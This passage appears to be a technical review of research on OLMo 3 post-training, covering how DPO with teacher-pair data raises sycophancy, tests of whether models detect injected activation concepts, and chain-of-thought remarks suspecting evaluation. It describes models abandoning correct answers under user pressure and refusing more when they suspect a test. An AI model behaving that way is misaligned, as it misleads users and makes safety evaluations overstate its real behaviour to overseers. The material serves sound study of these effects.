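Blank and colleagues relate the student's sycophancy to the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ is the rate of the model that writes the chosen responses and $s_R$ that of the model that writes the rejected ones. The reason lies in DPO's implicit reward. Let $p_C(y \mid x)$ and $p_R(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the two teachers give to a response. Take two responses to a prompt, one from each teacher, in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

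$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

DPO models the same probability as $\sigma$ of the difference between two implicit rewards. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward that fits the labels best is therefore $\ln(p_C/p_R)$. Setting this equal to $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives the ideal student:

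$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training makes a behavior more likely if the chosen teacher does it more often than the rejected one, even if both do it rarely. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections about 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the reward for giving in is $\ln 22.5 \approx 3.11$. The reward for standing firm is $\ln(0.864/0.994) \approx -0.14$. With $\beta = 1$, the difference of 3.25 multiplies the odds of giving in by about 26. This raises the SFT model's odds from 1 to 7 to 3.7 to 1, a rate of 79%. Swapping the chosen and rejected teachers divides the odds by about 26 instead, and the rate falls to about 0.6%.

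The actual rates were 38.1% and 0.6%, so the calculation correctly predicts both directions but not the size of the rise. A close match would be a coincidence anyway, because Ai2's version of DPO uses $\beta = 5$ and divides by the length of the response. More importantly, the formula applies to prompts that resemble the training data, which contain almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact. The formula doesn't explain why the student picks up the teachers' behaviour in conversations it never trained on.

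### How well the ratio predicts the student

To test the relation more widely, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on the same prompts, with responses from nine teachers in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, always pairing teachers from the same family. The log ratio explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. The GPT-judged data also fit the trend when the team calculated one average rate for the models that wrote the chosen responses and another for those that wrote the rejected ones, weighting each model by how many of those responses it wrote.

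This fit depends heavily on one teacher. Counting the original pair, the appendix lists 16 pairs, and the six with the most extreme ratios all include Qwen3-0.6B. Across the other ten, the published rates give an $R^2$ of only about 0.18. Some of those pairs fit badly:

| Chosen over rejected | Teachers' rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
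| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% and 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 26.3% and 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |

In these experiments, the larger teacher is usually also the more sycophantic one, so size could explain some of the effect. The exceptions are the Qwen3 14B and 4B pair and the OLMo 2 pair, in which the smaller model is more sycophantic. With the Qwen pair, the student became more sycophantic when the larger model wrote the chosen responses, the opposite of what the log ratio predicts. With the OLMo 2 pair, the student became more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote them, as the log ratio predicts. The OLMo 2 pair may be the fairer test because its teachers' sycophancy rates differ more, but each student comes from a single training run. There is strong evidence that the choice of teachers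 causes the change in the student, but weaker evidence that the teachers' measured sycophancy rates are the reason.

### Contrast and imitation

SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, even though the team used a higher learning rate for SFT. If the student had simply copied Qwen3-32B's style, SFT should have worked as well as DPO.

Six other objectives that use rejected as well as chosen responses raised the rate to at least DPO's level. KTO gave 33.6%, SimPO 39.2% and ORPO 44.1%. The other three were IPO and two versions of APO, which are further alternatives to the DPO loss. The highest figure, 44.5% for one of the APO versions, is unreliable because almost half of that model's second answers contained no readable choice. The learning rate for ORPO was also eight times that for DPO, so the figures don't rank the objectives. They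 do show that the rise isn't peculiar to DPO's formula. (The next section covers another property linked to contrastive training, the detection of injected concepts.)

### Swapping the responses in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs all came from a judged pool of models, did not become more sycophantic during DPO. Its sycophancy rate was 11.4% after SFT, 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% in the final model.

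Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and the prompts from its DPO data, but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The sycophancy rate rose to 27.0%, and to 28.6% when they used OLMo 3's complete DPO data instead. Because the first run changed only the responses, neither the base model nor the prompts can explain why OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 differ. So DPO can lower sycophancy or more than double it from the same checkpoint.

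The team suggests choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates or having a judge pick responses from a large pool, but neither is reliable on its own. The two Llama teachers in the table have nearly equal rates, yet their student's rate still rose from 12.5% to 21.9%. OLMo 2 7B Instruct, whose preference data came mostly from a judged pool, gives in 46.4% of the time, more than any released OLMo 3 checkpoint in the study. The study didn't include OLMo 2's SFT and DPO checkpoints, so it is unclear when in training this sycophancy arose.

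### Objections that name a wrong answer

The 11 objections leave the model to find another answer by itself. Blank and colleagues also tried six that name a wrong option, and the results look very different:

| Model | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
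| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, then DPO with Qwen3 pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

Blank and colleagues say this doesn't affect their conclusions, which rest on comparisons between models rather than on absolute rates. But the comparisons change too. OLMo 3 already gives in almost every time after SFT, so DPO can barely raise the rate. The 22.5-fold difference between the Qwen teachers disappears, and the smaller one is slightly more sycophantic. In Tülu 3, the Qwen pairs lower the rate by almost 12 points.

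Delta-learning data therefore made the models readier to abandon an answer when the user supplied no replacement, which is a narrower finding than "DPO makes the model sycophantic". Qwen3-0.6B very rarely changed its answer after those objections, but this may reflect a tendency to repeat the last option mentioned rather than firmness. That tendency would also explain why it so often accepts an option the user names. The test measures how readily a model changes its answer, which is only one part of what people usually mean by sycophancy. Consistent with this, a system prompt describing the SFT model as extremely sycophantic and always agreeing with the user raised the rate of changed answers by only 0.8 points, while one saying that it yields to social pressure and changes its answers raised it by 16.

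### Looking for the responsible examples

If a few thousand bad examples caused the rise, developers could find and delete them. Blank and colleagues first looked for examples of the behaviour itself. They searched the 10,000 multi-turn conversations by keyword, checked the results with a language model, and found 11 in which the user corrected the model on a fact. In all 11, both responses complied with the user's request, and the chosen one was just better written.

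They then tried probe-based data attribution, which Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, developed to trace a change in behaviour to individual preference pairs. The method represents both the change and each pair as vectors of activations. Let $\bar a(x, y)$ be the SFT model's mean activation at one layer over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a prompt whose response changes from $y_{\text{old}}$ to $y_{\text{new}}$ during DPO, and for a pair with responses $y_c$ and $y_r$, the vectors are

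$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(x, y_{\text{new}}) - \bar a(x, y_{\text{old}}), \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(x', y_c) - \bar a(x', y_r)$$

The researchers average the first vector over many prompts and rank all the pairs by their cosine similarity with it. Training on a pair with high similarity should push the model toward the new behaviour. They then remove the top-ranked pairs and retrain to test whether those pairs were a cause of the behaviour.

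The method had worked well on OLMo 2 7B. Xiao and Aranguri had found that its DPO model sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with an unrelated formatting instruction, although the SFT model refused them. The harmful response rate was 7.6%. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, out of 378,341, lowered it to 2.9%. Switching the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs lowered it to 1.7%, but switching them on 30,000 random pairs also lowered it to 5.0%, so part of the effect isn't specific to the top-ranked pairs. A variant of the method had identified four over-represented source models, and removing every pair whose chosen response came from one of them lowered the rate to 1.2%. The ranking made the cause plain, because in many of the top pairs the judge had preferred a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused.

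The same kind of filtering failed for sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs, and the rate of sycophancy hardly changed. They had taken the activations for the new responses from the DPO model instead of the SFT model, a variant that Xiao and Aranguri had tested and found worse. That change is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, because Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a sycophancy direction from the SFT checkpoint alone, and using it to remove 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

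A third method, logit-linear selection, gave a similar result. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The system prompt here was the one about yielding to social pressure. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs, and with Ai2's training settings there was no difference. The method worked on an older preference dataset that wasn't built by delta learning.

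Sycophancy instead grows with the number of delta-learning pairs. Random samples of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 75,000 pairs gave sycophancy rates of 14.3%, 17.9%, 27.3% and 31.1%. This helps explain why filtering fails. If every delta-learning pair contributes a little to sycophancy, removing 60,000 pairs from the full mix still leaves enough to produce nearly the whole effect.

### A general preference for agreement

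*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy to the preference labels. If annotators tend to prefer responses that endorse what the user believes, a reward model can learn to favor agreement, even if no single example looks sycophantic. Training a language model against that reward model will then amplify agreement.

Their theory gives a condition that researchers can check. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and let $y_1$ be a response that endorses it and $y_0$ one that corrects it. The bias for that prompt is the average log odds that the endorsement wins:

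$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

The average covers responses from the model before preference training. If the reward model can represent the preferences exactly, it gives endorsements a higher mean reward precisely when $B(x)$ is positive. When $B(x)$ is positive, light training against the reward model therefore makes endorsement more common. Endorsements can win more than half the time on average without making $B(x)$ positive. For example, if they win with probability 0.6 in nine comparisons and 0.01 in a tenth, they win 54% of the time on average, but $B(x)$ is slightly negative.

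Shapira and colleagues tested how common such a bias is by having public reward models score responses to factual questions in which the user was mistaken. For each question, the models scored 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-reward response from several samples made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

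Blank and colleagues used a language-model judge to check OLMo 3's DPO data for this bias. Chosen and rejected responses endorsed the user's view about equally often (5.9% and 6.4%). Among 3,761 pairs in which the user held a false belief and only one response endorsed it, the endorsing response was chosen 10.6% of the time. When the belief was true, it was chosen 87.3% of the time. Taken at face value, these labels should train the model to correct users' false beliefs. A general preference for agreement in the data therefore can't explain the rise.

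The check is limited because the theory averages over the student's own responses, whereas the judge scored the teachers', and because a false belief in a user's first message differs from an objection to a correct answer. The two accounts also overlap, since Shapira and colleagues' basic result, that preference training increases whatever goes along with higher reward, holds for any reward, including DPO's implicit one. In delta learning, that reward comes from the difference between two models, with no annotator or judge involved. Their explanation may well be right for human feedback even though it fails for this dataset.

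### Blocking the sycophancy direction during DPO

Since filtering hardly helped, Fel and colleagues changed the loss. They computed a sycophancy direction in the SFT model and ran DPO on the unchanged pairs with an added penalty. The penalty grows the more that direction affects the margin between chosen and rejected responses in DPO's loss. The model can still represent sycophancy, but training discourages it from using that representation to tell the two responses apart.

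With the best version of the penalty, OLMo 3 7B was about as sycophantic as the SFT model and kept almost all of DPO's benchmark gains. Data filtering and penalties on individual examples did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less from DPO. The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, whereas Blank and colleagues had trained only 7B and 8B students.

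This is better causal evidence than a comparison between training stages could give, because the data stayed the same and only the use of one direction changed. It suggests that DPO raises sycophancy largely through a representation that already exists after SFT. It is still unclear what in the responses activates that representation. The tokens with the strongest activations were mostly formatting and sentence boundaries, and they looked no more sycophantic than the top tokens for a random direction.

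The penalty also changed the representation somewhat. Used as a frozen probe, the original direction separated sycophantic from other responses with an AUROC of 0.981 before training and 0.931 after. A refitted probe still separated them perfectly. A developer who trains against a direction should therefore refit the probe before using it to monitor the finished model.

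## Detection of injected concepts after preference optimization

In the sycophancy experiments, objectives that contrast chosen with rejected responses changed OLMo 3 7B more than imitation did. After DPO, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct can sometimes detect that researchers have added a vector to its activations. The same contrast appears to produce this ability, which has no obvious connection to the preference data.

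In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues tracked a model's ability to detect injected concepts through Ai2's checkpoints, then retrained the model under different conditions to find what causes the ability. They used a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised for Claude models.

### The test and its score

For a concept such as bread, the researchers record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words to get a steering vector $v_c$. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, and they ask whether it detects one and what it is about. On injection trials they add $\alpha v_c$ to the residual stream at one layer, and on control trials they add nothing.

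A judge model reads each response and decides whether it claims a detection and whether it names the right concept. The detection rate $T$ is the share of injection trials on which the model claims a detection, and the false positive rate $F$ is the share of control trials on which it does. The score is $T - F$. Here is how it works out for five imaginary models:

| Model's behaviour | $T$ | $F$ | Score |
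|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always says no | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Says yes very often | 90% | 85% | +5 |
| Rarely says yes | 10% | 0% | +10 |

A model that always outputs "yes" detects every injection but scores zero, because it gives the same answer on control trials. The last model scores highest even though it misses nine injections out of ten, since it never reports a detection on a control trial.

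Scores can also be negative. The judge counts garbled responses as "no", and a strong injection can garble a response. Suppose a model claims a detection at the same rate $f$ on both kinds of trial, except that the injection garbles a share $g$ of its responses. Then

$$T - F = f(1-g) - f = -fg$$

When $f$ is 80% and $g$ is 15%, the score is −12 points, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects injections and denies them.

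### From the base model to DPO

The base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B often claim to detect a thought whether or not one was injected. With injections at layer 25 and a strength of 4, the SFT checkpoint scores −11.5 points. The DPO checkpoint scores +9.8 and is the first with a false positive rate near zero, so it detects only about one injection in ten. It both detects the injection and names the concept in 3.5% of injection trials.

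Google's Gemma 3 27B shows a similar contrast between its base and finished versions. The base model reported an injected concept on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers gave almost no information about whether a concept had been injected. The finished model scores +38.2.

The prompt format could explain part of such a contrast. Macar and colleagues gave base models the conversation as plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels instead of a chat template. But the finished Gemma model made no false claims in plain text either, so the format alone probably doesn't explain the base model's behaviour.

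The team computed the concept vectors separately for each checkpoint, so DPO could have raised the score partly by making them sharper. Injecting the SFT model's vectors into the DPO model would test this.

### Retraining from the SFT checkpoint

To find out which parts of DPO matter, Macar and colleagues trained add-on matrices (LoRA) on 5,000 preference pairs drawn at random from Ai2's public data. Each run made one pass over the pairs, in 625 updates. All runs started from the SFT checkpoint except one, which started from the base model.

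| Training | Score | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Margin loss with a divergence penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| SFT on chosen responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on chosen responses with a divergence penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
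| SFT on rejected responses | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| Standard DPO from the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |

Imitating the chosen responses doesn't help, so exposure to better text can't be the cause. DPO's reference model, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point, isn't the cause either, since DPO works almost as well without it and SFT with a penalty for diverging from the starting model still fails. The margin loss, which requires only that the chosen response be more probable per token than the rejected one by a set amount, does as well as DPO, so DPO's particular formula isn't essential.

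Shuffling swaps the two labels in a random half of the pairs. The model sees the same texts under the same loss, but the labels no longer consistently mark one kind of response as better, and the score is close to zero. Reversing every label makes the score worse than the SFT checkpoint's. Based on these runs, Macar and colleagues attribute detection to the contrast between a better and a worse response. The run from the base model shows that SFT isn't required, although that model had already seen instructions in OLMo's midtraining data.

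Some details weaken this conclusion. The shuffled run still gained 12 points over the SFT checkpoint, nearly half of standard DPO's gain of 26, even though its data contained no consistent preference to learn. The reversed run may have damaged the model, as reversing the labels did in the sycophancy experiments. Because the judge counts incoherent answers as "no", such damage could lower the measured detection rate.

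Contrast isn't sufficient either. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, DPO scored −0.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.01 it scored +5.8. A larger $\beta$ lets the loss fall after a smaller change in the probabilities, so the run at 0.5 may have changed the model too little. On Gemma's base model, the best of three DPO runs reached +4.6, far below the finished model's score. Macar and colleagues suspect that Google's recipe includes stages or data they couldn't reproduce.

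### No necessary data domain

When Macar and colleagues removed the safety pairs, the score fell only from +14.4 to +11.5. Those pairs are the most likely place to find denials of inner experience, and training on such denials would be an obvious way to stop false claims. The score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 when the researchers removed each of eight domains in turn, including code, mathematics and science.

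They also trained on one domain at a time. Multilingual pairs gave +14.9 points, and safety pairs gave +3.8 ± 2.7. The paper's main text says every domain is sufficient, but a table caption in its appendix says none is. The safety result is too close to zero to show whether every domain is sufficient.

The domains have different prompts, but they may share delta learning's contrast between a large and a small teacher. If the 32B data resemble the 7B data in this respect, the model could learn from any domain to write less like a very small model, which might include making fewer unfounded claims. Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy, would test this.

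### The circuit in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues mapped the internal mechanism in Gemma 3 27B rather than OLMo because Gemma has public transcoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce the output of an MLP block, a part of the transformer that processes each token separately.

The team injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found two groups of features. One group, the "gate" features, is mostly in layer 45 and later and pushes the answer toward "no". In ordinary text, the most important gate feature is active just before an emphatic "no". In the test, it is most active without an injection and weakens as the injection grows, whether the team adds or subtracts the concept's vector.

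"Evidence carriers" sit mainly in the layers just after the injection and become more active as it grows. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of topic. They suppress the gates. The steps are as follows:

1. The injected vector activates many evidence carriers.
2. The carriers together suppress the gates.
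3. With the gates suppressed, less pushes the answer toward "no", and the model can report a detection.

Interventions support this account. Resetting the top 200 or so gates to the values they have without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into control trials raised the rate of claimed detections to as much as 25.1%. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and the detection rate was still 13.8% after about 441,000 of them were reset.

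For pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well, the difference between the two concepts' vectors triggered detection in both directions 23.3% of the time. The simplest alternative explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a single "yes" direction, can't account for this because the difference could then trigger detection in only one direction.

The main gate responds much more weakly to injections in Gemma's base model than in the finished model, which suggests that post-training built or strengthened the gate. But the team studied both versions with a transcoder trained on the finished model, so the transcoder may describe the base model poorly. The connection to DPO is also indirect, because the DPO evidence comes from OLMo, while the circuit comes from Gemma, whose training recipe is undisclosed.

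### A default "no"

The circuit produces a default "no" that an injection can override, which leaves open what DPO taught OLMo. DPO may have made the model more sensitive to injections, or it may have revealed an existing sensitivity by teaching the model to answer "no" unless the evidence is strong.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Suppose a model has some internal amount of evidence for an injection and says "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. Let the evidence follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on control trials and 1 on injection trials. The distance between the means is the model's sensitivity, and it stays the same in both rows:

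| Threshold | $T$ | $F$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.9% | 97.7% | +2 |
| +2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | +14 |

Raising the threshold improves the score by 12 points without changing sensitivity. Garbled responses could then push the first row's score below zero, as in the earlier formula. A change in the threshold could therefore produce a pattern much like OLMo's.

The rates at which models named the concept follow the same pattern. The model trained with SFT on the chosen responses detected and named 4.6% of injections, compared with 3.5% for Ai2's DPO checkpoint. A model that often claims to detect an injection has more chances to name the concept, and the injected vector itself makes the concept's name more likely. Standard DPO in the retraining runs reached 7.0%, which is 2.4 points above SFT, a modest gain compared with the 28-point gap in the score.

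Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed OLMo 3.1 32B's activations on one sentence, either by adding random noise or by setting random entries to zero (dropout), and asked the model whether they had done so. The base model answered at chance. After SFT, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger, so it already had some ability to detect the disturbance.

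DPO then made "yes" less common at every injection strength. It also made "yes" less common for questions with no right answer, such as whether a researcher's coin flip landed on heads, but not for questions whose answer was clearly yes. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the threshold for saying "yes" without reducing sensitivity. This pattern also counts against the idea that safety training taught OLMo specifically to deny having internal states.

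The two studies seem to disagree about the SFT checkpoint, but their tests differ. Random noise has no meaning that could steer the answer toward a topic. Fornasiere and colleagues also read the most likely next token after a prefilled opening, so a garbled response couldn't count as a "no". One could settle the matter by measuring the probability of "yes" in the concept test at each OLMo checkpoint and computing the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

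The threshold also depends on the prompt. Gemma made no false claims on trials numbered 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples. A stated base rate, such as the 50% in the injection prompt, may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied judgments about texts, found that five of six model families (all but OLMo 3 Think) gave such a rate too little weight before post-training and too much after it.

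### Signals before post-training

Asking the model where an injection occurred avoids the threshold problem, because the model has to choose a place and can't say "no". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the words of one, and asked which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations.

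| Checkpoint | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The base model can therefore report the location of an injection without any post-training. The result depends heavily on the setting, which the team chose after looking at a range of settings. With injections at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the base model was right only 37.7% of the time, still well above chance.

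Fornasiere and colleagues found something similar with noise and dropout. OLMo's base model located the disturbed sentence almost perfectly when they compared only the two possible answers, but checkpoints from most of pretraining answered at chance.

Rubin and colleagues' probe already reached 37.2% with the random weights at the start of training, because attention carries traces of the injection to later tokens in any transformer. A high probe score is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Locating an injection is also easier than detecting one, since the question presupposes an injection. These results show that the raw signal exists before DPO, but they don't show that a base model could use it to answer the yes-or-no question.

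A post-trained model can also contain a signal that doesn't show in its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with a 32B Qwen model, removed the vector, and then asked the model about it. The probability of the model answering "yes" after an injection was 0.3%, but rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False positives rose by only 0.6%. The signal was strong in the late layers and dropped in the last two. A post by the same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) lists post-training and pretraining as possible causes of the drop.

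Training can bring out much more of a model's ability to detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues improved the finished Gemma model's reports by training a single vector that is added at one layer. On concepts not used in training, the detection rate rose by 74.7 points with no false positives. Training such a vector on OLMo's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints would show how much of the ability DPO creates.

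### Whether this is introspection

An injection might also push a model toward "yes" whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by asking during an injection whether the model believes that 1+1=3. The shift between "yes" and "no" on this question had a correlation of 0.999 with the shift on the detection question. This suggests that the model isn't really sensitive to injections, though the paper takes the correlation as proof that it is. If the injection moves both answers together, the answer to the detection question reveals little about whether the model detected the injection.

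This doesn't carry over directly to OLMo 3.1 32B. When Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed its activations and asked questions whose correct answer was no, it answered "yes" at most 17.1% of the time. Their perturbations weren't concept vectors, though, so it is still worth including such questions as a control in the concept test at each training stage.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object to calling this detection "introspection". In the usual test, the model's state is unusual only on trials where researchers change its activations, so Singh et al. added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models seem to detect that something is odd without distinguishing an intervention on their activations from a strange prompt.

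Singh and colleagues use "introspection" only for cases in which a model represents facts about its own representations. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length would pass many detection tests without representing any such facts. Macar and colleagues use a looser, functional definition. Their circuit shows that Gemma's reports depend on its internal state, but not that the model represents that state as its own. Gates that respond to evidence of an anomaly could work much like the simple rule.

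Stricter controls have so far given negative results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared real interventions on eight open-weight models with sham runs and with random disturbances of similar impact. No model reported the interventions better than chance. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer separated interventions from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

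## Evaluation awareness in the OLMo 3 Think reasoning models

Reasoning models such as OLMo 3 Think sometimes remark in their chain of thought, before answering, that the prompt may be a test. Researchers call this verbalized evaluation awareness. For instance, given a harmful request, the model may write that the user could be probing its limits. If a model is more cautious on prompts it identifies as possible tests, its safety scores will overstate how safely it behaves with real users.

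In May 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of OLMo 3 Think models on about 19 safety benchmarks. Around 3–6% of responses contained a remark about being tested, and the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the rest. The rate of these remarks nearly doubled from OLMo 3 32B Think to OLMo 3.1 32B Think, which differ only in how long Ai2 ran reinforcement learning.

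Ai2's own safety score rose by almost 15 points between the same two models. Remarks about being evaluated can't explain much of that rise unless they are far more common on Ai2's prompts. If the share of responses with such a remark goes from 3% to 6%, and the model refuses 18 points more often in those responses, the overall refusal rate rises by 0.03 × 18, or about half a point.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

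A study posted on a research forum in June 2026 used the same judge instructions to track the rate through the 32B model's training. At every checkpoint, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 444 prompts from five of the benchmarks (100 each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm).

| Stage | Checkpoints | Responses with a remark |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Five, up to step 656,000 | About 1.2% of chains of thought at the last one |
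| SFT | Several | High throughout, with a slight decline |
| DPO | The released one | Much lower on every benchmark |
| RLVR | Ten, from step 50 to step 2,300 | About 1.5 times higher at the end than at the start |

During RLVR, the rate increased most on Fortress, by a factor of 2 to 2.5, although it was the lowest of the five benchmarks. Fortress prompts are more realistic and give more context, so they look less like a test. The rates didn't rise steadily, but they mostly rose and fell together across benchmarks. Sampling noise would differ between benchmarks, so the model's overall tendency to suspect a test probably fluctuated.

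The released base model averaged about 15%, far above the last pretraining checkpoint. Midtraining and long-context training took place between the two. A reader of the study had an AI model run the published code on the intermediate checkpoints, and most of the increase appeared after the long-context training. This was a quick check described in a forum comment. The long-context data are public, so someone could search them for such remarks.

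The rate was also much higher by step 1,000 of SFT than in the base model. The cbai-eval-awareness rerun was meant to trace this early rise, but its page lists no results.

Why RLVR raises the rate is unknown. The rollouts are unreleased, so nobody can check whether responses with a remark earned higher rewards. RLVR could reinforce remarks just because they accompany correct answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models learn to anticipate what evaluators will reward and become aware of evaluation as a by-product. A commenter on the forum study suggested, more specifically, that if a verifier accepts only some of the valid answers, the model has to guess which format will be accepted, and so it starts to reason about the grader.

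Neither idea has direct evidence yet. Sampling new responses from the intermediate RLVR checkpoints and scoring them with Ai2's public reward code would show whether remarks and rewards go together. (A later section covers evaluation awareness in one of OpenAI's own reinforcement learning runs.)

### The preference data and the drop at DPO

To explain the changes at SFT and DPO, the forum study's researchers looked for remarks in the training data. They found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both stages' datasets, which allowed them to compare responses to identical prompts:

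| Response | Written by | Contains a remark |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | DeepSeek R1 | 21% |
| DPO chosen | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
| DPO rejected | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

The SFT figure is consistent with the measured rise, but the DPO figures are puzzling. Remarks are five times as common in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones, so DPO should have made them more common, yet the rate fell.

The researchers argue that the model learns to make fewer remarks because only 8% of the chosen responses contain one, still well below the 21% in the SFT data. That explanation would hold if this stage were SFT on the chosen responses, which would pull the model's rate toward 8%. But DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and here that includes the remarks.

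Commenters made this objection with a simple model in which each response either contains a remark or doesn't, independently of the other response in its pair. As in the calculation for sycophantic teachers, the rate of remarks should rise whenever they are more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, however rare they are in both. The measured rates are 8% for chosen responses and 1.6% for rejected ones, so under this model, when only one response in a pair contains a remark, it is the chosen one 84% of the time.

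The commenters called the simple model a caricature, and real DPO training differs from it in several ways that could explain the drop. DPO rewards whole responses, so remarks may decline because they tend to occur alongside something else it discourages, such as hesitant or rambling reasoning. DPO can also make both responses in a pair less likely, which can shift probability to responses unlike either teacher's. In the simple model, probability can move only between "remark" and "no remark".

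The audited prompts also make up only about 3% of the Think branch's preference data, which *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) puts at about 200,000 pairs. Pairs about mathematics or code could change the model's style of reasoning on every topic, including safety. And the researchers audited the 7B model's datasets but measured the drop in the 32B model. Rerunning DPO from the SFT checkpoint without the safety pairs would show whether those pairs matter.

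### Studies that do not find the drop

Before looking for a deeper explanation, it is worth checking whether the drop is real. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured the same stages with 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. They did this twice, once sampling three responses per prompt at random and once always taking the most likely token. The second run also allowed responses twice as long. These are the shares of responses with at least a weak sign of awareness:

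| Stage | 7B, random | 7B, most likely | 32B, random | 32B, most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
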